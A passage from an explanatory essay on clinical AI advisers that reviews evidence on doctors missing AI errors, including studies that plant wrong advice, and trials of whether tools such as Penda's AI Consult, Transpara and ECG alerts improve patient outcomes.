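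It also treats the doctor's own ability as fixed. If a year of using the 85% tool lowered her unaided accuracy from 80% to 76%, and she responded to its advice as before, her accuracy with the tool would fall from 86.6% to 84.8%. Yet a trial comparing her accuracy with and without the tool would find a gain of 8.8 points, up from 6.6, so the tool would appear more useful because it had weakened her skills.

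Finally, the formula leaves out omission errors, where a doctor misses a condition because the tool raised no alert. The tool for the rare condition raised no alert for 40 patients who had it. If the doctor would have recognised 20 of them unaided but now misses five of those because there was no alert, the tool has introduced five errors. One could add them to h·v by treating the absence of an alert as a "no", but a hospital that reviews only the tool's alerts will never find those five patients.

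## Whether doctors catch the tool's mistakes

In experiments, doctors miss many of an AI adviser's mistakes. Researchers usually mix wrong advice in with right advice deliberately and record how doctors respond to each. The break-even condition depends on how often a doctor gives up a correct answer for the tool's wrong one. Few experiments measure exactly that, so it matters what each one compared.

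### Experiments with planted errors

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an early test of whether radiologists catch an AI's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category of suspicion for cancer. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists picked the right category for 82.3% of images when the suggestion was right and for 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Not every wrong category would have harmed a patient, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step.

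Unlike those radiologists, who saw the suggestion whether they wanted it or not, the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) could leave the advice unread. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each case, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which doctors had been given the errors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95%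 confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages understate how badly the doctors did on the flawed cases, because both groups had sound advice on the other three. If the whole difference arose in the flawed cases, the leading diagnosis in those cases was right only about 62% of the time. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so accuracy probably fell further among those who read the wrong advice.

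Still, not all of this should be counted as harm, because Qazi's trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice. If the doctors would have diagnosed 75% of the cases with flawed advice correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 13 points, and the rest of the gap was the benefit they would have gained from right advice. Dratsch's figures have the same problem.

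Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with an AI model's assessment and some without. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. With effects of that size, a tool would lower accuracy overall if it gave the biased kind of advice in more than about one case in five.

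A newer experiment directly measured how often people accept wrong advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 written cases. Participants rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%), so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. But they accepted the other half of the wrong recommendations, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right and lost points for a bad decision. The result may not carry over well to doctors, since most participants were nurses, and all were recruited from a paid online panel without the researchers checking their professional licences.

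Doctors seem to follow deliberately harmful advice about as often. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the decisions targeted by manipulated advice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

There is less evidence on omission errors. Sánchez cites an experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. He considers the overall evidence on over-reliance too limited to establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts, because it comes from single studies or weak designs. That is a fair judgment about the effect's size, but its direction is harder to doubt, because radiologists, hospital clinicians and doctors with LLM training all did worse when the advice was wrong.

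### Why wrong advice gets through

Doctors may accept the tool's mistakes because agreeing with it saves effort. They can go on to the next patient instead of working out what is wrong with the diagnosis and finding a better one. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments above isolates it. Choudhury's group gave some participants 45 seconds per case and set no limit for the others, but the two sets of participants also saw different cases, so the comparison can't show whether haste made them less careful.

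LLMs also write well, and NEJM Clinician calls doctors' vulnerability to plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap". Testing this idea would require giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in clumsy wording, which Qazi's trial did not do. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because a category alone misled Dratsch's radiologists. Studies of whether doctors like an LLM's answers reveal little about whether they catch its mistakes. Ben Shitrit et al. (2026), for example, assessed physicians' satisfaction with answers to real clinical questions but not the accuracy of those answers.

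A run of good advice may make doctors less watchful. The first ten suggestions in Dratsch's experiment and the first four in Choudhury's were correct, which gave participants some reason to trust the tool before it made mistakes. Neither experiment included a group that saw errors from the start, so we can't tell how much the early correct advice mattered. But Choudhury and colleagues found that people who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next one more. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the earlier trust caused the later trust.

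Doctors may not become much more careful after they see the tool fail. In an experiment that Viñas and colleagues published in 2026, 223 doctors failed to learn from patients' results that contradicted the AI. Choudhury's participants learned only a little. More than half of the recommendations they saw were wrong, but their trust fell on average by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 21 cases, and it fell in only one of the two sets of cases. Doctors in most clinics get weaker feedback than this, since they often never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

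The best-supported explanation is that wrong advice is hard to check. If so, people who know more about the condition should catch more errors, as they did in Dratsch's experiment. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where 21 clinicians reviewed children's records with software that underlined signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 66.7% of the time, and trainees never were. This difference is weak evidence, because the published percentages imply only six such decisions by trained clinicians and four by trainees. Clinicians were highly confident whether the software was right or wrong, so those it misled had little sense that anything was wrong.

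Doctors can check an answer most quickly by comparing it with what they already know. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed physicians about using chatbots for clinical decisions, and the title of their study begins with the words *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*. Such a check works for a cardiologist who asks about heart failure, but much less well for a surgeon who asks about diabetes. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports on a study of 271 million questions that clinicians put to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. About 70% of the surgeons' questions concerned non-surgical topics. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice, who tend to have less experience to check answers against, asked 43.4 questions a month, compared with 29.9 for those with at least 20 years.

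### When doctors reject good advice

Doctors also ignore much of the advice they get from software. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible. The ignored red alerts at Penda are more troubling, because experts mostly considered the advice sound.

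Specialists may be particularly hard to persuade. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists relied little on AI advice, perhaps because they can examine the same skin lesion as the software and have years of practice judging such lesions.

Doctors who rarely rely on an AI do not necessarily judge its answers well. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, otology professors and trainee doctors diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the resulting diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, only 33 of 104 were correct. The professors rejected the AI's answer in about a third of their disagreements, more often than the trainees did, but only 11 of their 26 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis.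 The AI may also have been wrong about some of those images, so deferring to it might not have made the professors right every time, but they had less reason to overrule it than they supposed.

After AI support, doctors in this study corrected 384 mistakes but changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct first answer, so wrong advice cannot explain the change. Perhaps the doctors doubted their first answer on a second look. The other 13 changes followed a disagreement with the AI. Wrong advice did little harm here mainly because the AI was seldom wrong when it disagreed with a doctor.

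*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study from October 2026 in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed the advice came from. This counts against the idea that doctors reject advice, or defer to it, simply because a machine produced it. But doctors consult a specialist because they expect her to know more than they do, and they rarely check her answer from scratch. If they treat an AI the same way, patients are safe only if the AI is about as reliable as the specialist.

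Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same clinic. A doctor may dismiss ten drug alerts in a morning and then accept the dose a chatbot gives her. The alerts interrupt her and have often been wrong, whereas she asked the chatbot for the dose because she did not know it.

### What planted errors reveal about rare ones

The AI's advice was wrong for 30% of Dratsch's 40 test images, for half of the cases given to Qazi's treatment group and for 11 of Choudhury's 21 cases. A hospital probably wouldn't buy a tool it knew was wrong this often. The experiments therefore exaggerate how many mistakes would reach patients if hospitals used a good tool. If clinicians accept half of all wrong advice, they will follow wrong advice in 25 of every 100 cases with a tool that is wrong about half of patients, and in one of every 100 with a tool that is wrong about 2% of them.

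But a doctor is probably less likely to catch any particular error when errors are rare, partly because her attention fades and partly because she has more reason to defer to the tool. Suppose she gets a yes-or-no decision right 80% of the time, and her errors and the tool's are independent. If the tool is right half of the time, it is right in only one in five of their disagreements, so she should usually keep her own answer. If it is right 98% of the time, it is right in about 92% of their disagreements, so the sensible policy is to side with it. If she follows that policy, she will also side with the tool when it is wrong, and she can avoid this over-reliance only if something about the case reveals the error.

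Natural errors may also be harder to recognise than planted ones, which must be clear enough for the researchers' experts to agree that they are errors. A strong model's remaining mistakes are likely to occur in confusing or incomplete cases, where the doctor is also unsure. But clinics offer some protection that written cases leave out. A pharmacist may query the dose, a test may contradict the diagnosis, or the patient may come back no better, though by then the mistake may already have harmed them.

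Experiments that plant errors in 30% to 50% of cases probably overstate the total harm from a tool that is rarely wrong, but understate the chance that a doctor will miss any one of its mistakes. None of the experiments described here tested this with a tool that is wrong once in 50 or 100 cases. That would take a much larger study, because Qazi's 44 doctors judged 264 cases between them and would have seen only about five errors at an error rate of 2%.

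### What helps doctors catch errors

Jabbour's experiment found no clear benefit from explanations, which are meant to help doctors notice when the tool reached its answer for a bad reason. Some clinicians saw heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. Biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with the heatmaps and 11.3 points without them, a difference small enough to be chance. A heatmap helps only if the doctor recognises that the model used the wrong part of the image and draws the right conclusion from that.

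*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones were shown X-rays of arms and hands with the AI's diagnosis, its percentage confidence and heatmaps. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right about only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, which makes it a good example of a tool released too early. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students were looking at images that showed an abnormality.

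Everyone in Rainey's study gave an answer before seeing the AI's, but this evidently did not fully protect them from its mistakes. It is unclear whether answering first helped at all, because nobody saw the AI's answer first. Everett's trial compared the two orders but did not plant errors, so it cannot show whether answering first helps doctors catch them. Answering first does at least record the doctor's own opinion, which makes over-reliance much easier to measure.

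The evidence on training has a similar gap. All the doctors in Qazi's study had completed the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still misled them. Because the study had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training to counter automation bias, but they did not test it. Courses about bias may also be the wrong kind, since being more suspicious won't help a doctor find a dosing mistake if they don't know the correct dose. Sánchez notes that gaps in medical knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

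Warning doctors about a particular answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, repeated the design of Qazi's trial with a newer model. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. To set realistic expectations, the researchers showed the treatment group ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. For each case, these doctors also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived by averaging ratings from three LLMs of different model families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

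Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on each. That would be a substantial improvement, but the confidence interval is wide enough that the true gain could be very small. The trial tested the two cues together, so either one may have produced most of the gain. The traffic light also gave doctors a second opinion from three other models, so they may have caught more errors without being more vigilant. That isn't a reason to avoid the light, but a hospital that relied on it would need to know how often it is green for a wrong answer, which will happen whenever the other models make the same mistake.

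### Better detection or less trust

A warning can make doctors reject more wrong advice simply by making them reject more advice of every kind. This will improve their scores in an experiment with many planted errors, but it could harm patients in a clinic.

A hypothetical doctor is right in 70% of cases when she ignores the AI's advice. When she follows it, she is right only when the AI is. A general warning leads her to ignore the advice in another 20 of every 100 cases, whether it is right or wrong. She then gets 14 more cases right for every 100 with wrong advice, but six more wrong for every 100 with right advice. A better warning would make her ignore another 20 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice without changing her response to right advice. The table shows how each warning affects her overall accuracy.

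| Type of warning | Half of the advice is wrong | 5% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General warning that lowers trust in all advice | +4 points | −5 points |
| Specific warning that affects only wrong advice | +7 points | +0.7 points |

The general warning would appear to work in a trial like Qazi's but would make care worse with a fairly good tool. In this example, it does harm whenever less than 30% of the advice is wrong. The specific warning helps in both settings, but it helps less as the tool improves because there are fewer errors to catch.

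The published result of the nudge trial is a single score for all six cases, so it does not distinguish between these possibilities. The traffic light was designed to turn red or amber mainly for the flawed recommendations, while the statement about benchmark accuracy applied to all six. Comparing the two groups on the three cases with sound advice would separate the effects. If doctors who saw the cues did as well on those cases as the control group, the cues improved detection. If they did worse, part of the gain came from wariness that also led them to reject good advice.

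Doctors' reported trust in the tool doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes either, so a hospital can't take a survey that finds its doctors suitably sceptical as proof that they do. Choudhury's participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about three-quarters of a point on the seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones. In Rainey's study, participants trusted the AI less at the end than at the beginning, but it still didn't improve their accuracy when it was wrong.

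### Measuring detection in routine care

Measuring how often doctors catch errors in ordinary practice, with the tool they actually use, would settle the question. A hospital would take a random sample of all the tool's advice, including cases in which it raised no alarm. Experts would judge each piece of advice without knowing what the doctor had done. The hospital could then calculate what share of the wrong advice doctors rejected, and what share of the right advice.

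Large datasets from routine care exist, but they mostly record how often clinicians agreed with the AI. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's first choice in 60.9%. As with Watson for Oncology, agreement does not show that the advice was right, and here the AI may also have influenced the clinicians' diagnoses.

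In Zeltzer's study of virtual visits, independent experts rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the doctors' decisions, according to prolekare.cz. But the doctors may not have read the AI's advice. Software can easily log whether a doctor opened a recommendation and for how long. Without such a log, researchers can't tell whether doctors gave the advice too little weight or never saw it.

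It is harder to find out what the doctor would have done alone. The record contains her first opinion if she enters a diagnosis before the tool responds, as clinicians do with AI Consult, but usually not if she uses a chatbot. If doctors do not yet depend on the tool, a hospital could withhold its advice in a random sample of visits and compare the decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used written cases to compare the plans of critical care physicians who saw AI advice with the plans of those who did not. The researchers also calculated how often physicians would have chosen the best treatment if they had always agreed with the AI, which is a simple test of whether their disagreements did any good.

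Such a study would have to be large if the tool rarely makes mistakes. A hospital needs roughly 100 cases of wrong advice to estimate the share that doctors catch to within about ten percentage points. If the tool gives wrong advice for about 2% of patients, experts would have to review around 5,000 visits to find that many cases. A network as large as Penda handles 5,000 visits in about four days, so the main demand would be on the experts' time.

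## Whether patients do better

Even when clinicians catch a tool's mistakes, its good advice may not make patients healthier. AI Consult's alert led to a better prescription for the child with diarrhoea in Nairobi, but the child would very probably have recovered even with the unnecessary metronidazole.

### Process and outcome

Researchers who measure the quality of care distinguish process from outcome. Process is what clinicians do, such as taking a full history, recording the right diagnosis or following a guideline. Outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards, such as recovery or death.

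In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care to argue that a better process doesn't necessarily mean better care. Some process measures are closely linked to patients' recovery, but others were widely adopted on weak evidence. For instance, a clinic can record every patient's blood pressure without treating anyone whose pressure is high. Ranji fears that researchers will again mistake better process for better care when they study AI, because many studies score how well it gathers information or chooses a diagnosis, often with simulated patients. He was replying to Emanuel's group, but his argument applies equally to AI that only advises.

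Outcomes can mislead too, especially when patients report them. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients seem to have been happier when they left with the drug they expected. A tool that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions could therefore improve care and still score worse on such a measure.

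### The 2025 rollout at Penda

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it took part. Penda ran this as a quality-improvement project, but it assigned the clinicians in a way equivalent to randomisation, which makes the comparison stronger than one would expect from such a project. Korom and colleagues report comparing 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

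Physicians then read the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in visits where clinicians had the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

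The physicians saw only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who listened to a child's chest but didn't record it would appear to have skipped the examination. Better record-keeping may therefore explain part of the improvement, particularly the 32% fall in history-taking errors, which was the largest. It is less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions, because clinicians have to record a drug to prescribe it.

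OpenAI funded the study and selected the 108 physicians who rated the notes, 29 of whom were from Kenya. The physicians did not know which notes came from which group, so they could not easily have favoured the tool. Two of OpenAI's models also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger falls in treatment errors, of 22% and 19%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians using the tool had already revised their notes in response to an LLM.

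The study did not establish a benefit to patients. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the call. Unplanned return visits were almost equally common in the two groups, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

AI Consult might help prevent some deaths, as two cases suggest. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. It was running in shadow mode, so nobody at the clinic could see its several red alerts, which called for closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after red alerts recommended oxygen. The clinician may not have seen them, because alerts were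 not appearing reliably that month. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, but nobody can know whether acting on the alerts would have saved either patient.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a trial designed to measure what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. By 16 July 2025 they had enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

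The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient died, came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew whether the clinician had used the tool.

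Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Odds are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who don't, so for a rare event they are almost the same as the risk. The adjusted result suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

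### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

More patients failed in the AI group, yet the adjusted ratio favours AI. Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be about 1.08. A reversal like this can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates, as in this invented example:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
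| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic. It looks harmful in the combined figures only because most of the patients it was used for attended clinic A, where failures are common with or without it. An adjusted analysis, which compares patients within the same clinic, shows the benefit.

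Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their trial, but the share of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, so chance could easily leave one clinic with mostly AI users. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which also suggests that the raw totals are misleading.

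The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it is not strong evidence of a benefit. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That difference of 32 patients is large compared with the roughly 100 treatment failures in each group, though small compared with the 9,691 patients enrolled. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Listeners could easily have thought that treatment failed for fewer patients in the AI group, when the actual count was slightly higher.

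This trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, within a range from 13 fewer to one more. Because the trial could not rule out a worthwhile improvement, Ranji goes a little too far in citing it as a case in which "the process improved, but the outcome did not."

### What changed in the clinics

AI Consult did improve the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record.

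The trial also measured how clinicians handled particular conditions, and the tool made little difference. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics from clinicians with AI Consult and 79% from those without it. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed for it, compared with 5.5% in the other group, and were no more likely to start treatment. Results for malaria drugs and child malnutrition were also similar in the two groups. Some of these groups of patients were small, but the results suggest that care improved less than it appeared to on paper.

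Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the LLM cost 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts, which helps to explain why so little changed. Experts found fault with only about 4% of the red alerts they reviewed. Penda had coached clinicians and compared their figures during the rollout, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% once this coaching began. Agweyu's group added no incentives of this kind, because it wanted to see the tool's effect in routine use.

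Two other features of the trial may have hidden part of the benefit. Many of the 103 clinical officers had presumably worked at Penda during the rollout, so some of those now working without AI Consult may already have learned from it. Fourteen days is also a short time for a failure to show. The patient whose anaemia a clinician had overlooked would probably not have counted as a failure by then, and the child with the heart condition, whom Vyonne Njeri says she would have sent home if not for the alert, might not have either.

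### What the trial can say about safety

Seventeen patients without AI Consult and 14 with it went into hospital or died, and the reviewers blamed none of these events on the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but much less so about rare ones, because a true rate of serious harm of up to about one in 1,600 could still produce no cases among 4,693 patients. Across the 400,000 visits a year that Korom and colleagues give for Penda, that rate would mean about 250 patients harmed each year. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival, the patients a missed warning could harm most.

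The first version of AI Consult gives more reason for concern. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, published by Agweyu's group in *Nature Health*, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 other cases, clinicians who had seen the advice fully removed a risk present in their first notes. By the break-even rule, the tool did more good than harm only if those 67 recommendations were on average less than about 1.8 times as serious as the risks removed.

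Penda's own staff had found nothing unsafe in 100 outputs from that version. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. A hospital that relies on its own audit to show a tool is safe should have outsiders review some of the same cases.

### Breast screening

The MASAI trial tested a much narrower tool, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The trial followed about 106,000 Swedish women who entered in 2021 and 2022, and its final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

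The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next scheduled mammogram or within two years of the last one. This rate is closer to a patient outcome than the number of cancers found. Detecting more harmless cancers, which would never have caused symptoms, raises the number found but does not reduce the number of interval cancers. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

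There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with the standard two human readers, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is within that margin. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes it as a 12% reduction. Confirming a difference that small would take about 1.2 million women.

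The details are still encouraging. Women in the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). Radiologists using AI also found a higher share of all cancers, and the gain was in invasive cancers, so the extra cancers they found are less likely to be mostly harmless. Together with the 44% cut in reading work, this is good evidence that the software can save radiologists' time without making screening worse for women. But the trial did not measure deaths, and it tested one product in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, adds that the radiologists had moderate to high experience, so less experienced ones may not do as well.

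In MASAI, a radiologist could disregard the software's marks on an image, but the software determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The trial therefore gives limited support to tools that only advise. It also does not show what the software would add in a country where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, and neither does the 2008 trial of older computer-aided detection.

### Electrocardiogram alerts

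The strongest evidence that an AI adviser can save lives comes from Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software that used electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict which hospital patients were likely to die. The researchers randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. For high-risk patients in the AI group, the physician received a warning that ended "Please intensively attend to the patient’s conditions", according to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*. The software served only as an adviser, since the physician could open the tracing and the prediction but was free to do nothing.

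Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The benefit was concentrated among patients whose tracings the software rated high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). These patients also received more intensive care when their physicians got the warning, which may explain the lower death rate, though the researchers say the exact mechanism is still unclear.

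The result needs to be replicated before hospitals rely on it. The confidence interval barely excludes no effect. A trial of this size had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it found, and trials with so little power tend to overstate the benefit when they find one. In addition, the same physicians treated patients in both groups. If the warnings drew attention or intensive care beds away from patients without warnings, worse care for those patients could explain some of the difference.

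A similar tool had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a randomised trial of software for detecting hearts that pump out too little blood. Death rates were 4.3% with AI and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). Doctors would normally follow up such a finding with an ultrasound scan of the heart, but they ordered one for 17.1% of patients with AI and 17.3% without it. Since the tool did not lead to more scans, it is unsurprising that death rates were similar.

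### Which tools have shown a benefit

Few trials of medical AI have deaths as their main outcome. Topol, in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, counted 88 earlier randomised trials, none of which was designed mainly to reduce deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found only the Taiwanese trial with lower mortality as its main result.

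The evidence so far is stronger for narrow tools that make one kind of prediction. The Taiwanese alert covered hospital patients, many of them seriously ill, and doctors could respond at once with closer care. AI Consult advised on everything from missing blood pressure readings to antibiotics, mostly for people who would recover anyway. Any benefits it has are spread thinly over many conditions. But the second electrocardiogram trial and Epic's first sepsis model show that being narrow isn't enough, because the advice also has to change what doctors do.

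No published trial seems to have shown that an LLM newer than GPT-4o improves patients' recovery or survival when it advises doctors. The trial in Kenya was one of the first in the world to test generative AI on patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Some newer trials still mainly measure the care doctors give rather than how patients do. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of 66 emergency physicians in San Diego that ended in July 2025. Some of the physicians received an LLM's feedback on whether they had followed the standard steps for treating sepsis, and the others did not. The main outcome was how often they followed those steps, and deaths were a secondary outcome. The feedback came when the patient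 was discharged, too late to change that patient's emergency care.

The main weakness in the Kenyan trial was that clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the alerts, even though most were sound. A stronger model might notice problems that GPT-4o missed, but it would not by itself fix this weakness.

### How large a trial would have to be

The rarer the outcome and the smaller the expected benefit, the more patients a trial needs. If p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

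n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional level of significance. Agweyu and colleagues also allowed for patients who share a clinician, which raises the number by half, and for losing 10% of patients. With the same allowances, the totals for both groups together are roughly these:

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed |
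|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.8% | 240,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.36% | 0.27% | 200,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients, hoping to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was optimistic for a tool that clinicians could ignore. Their best estimate, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, would take about 36,000 patients to confirm. For outcomes such as hospital admission and death, they estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that an adequate trial would need about 139,000 people.

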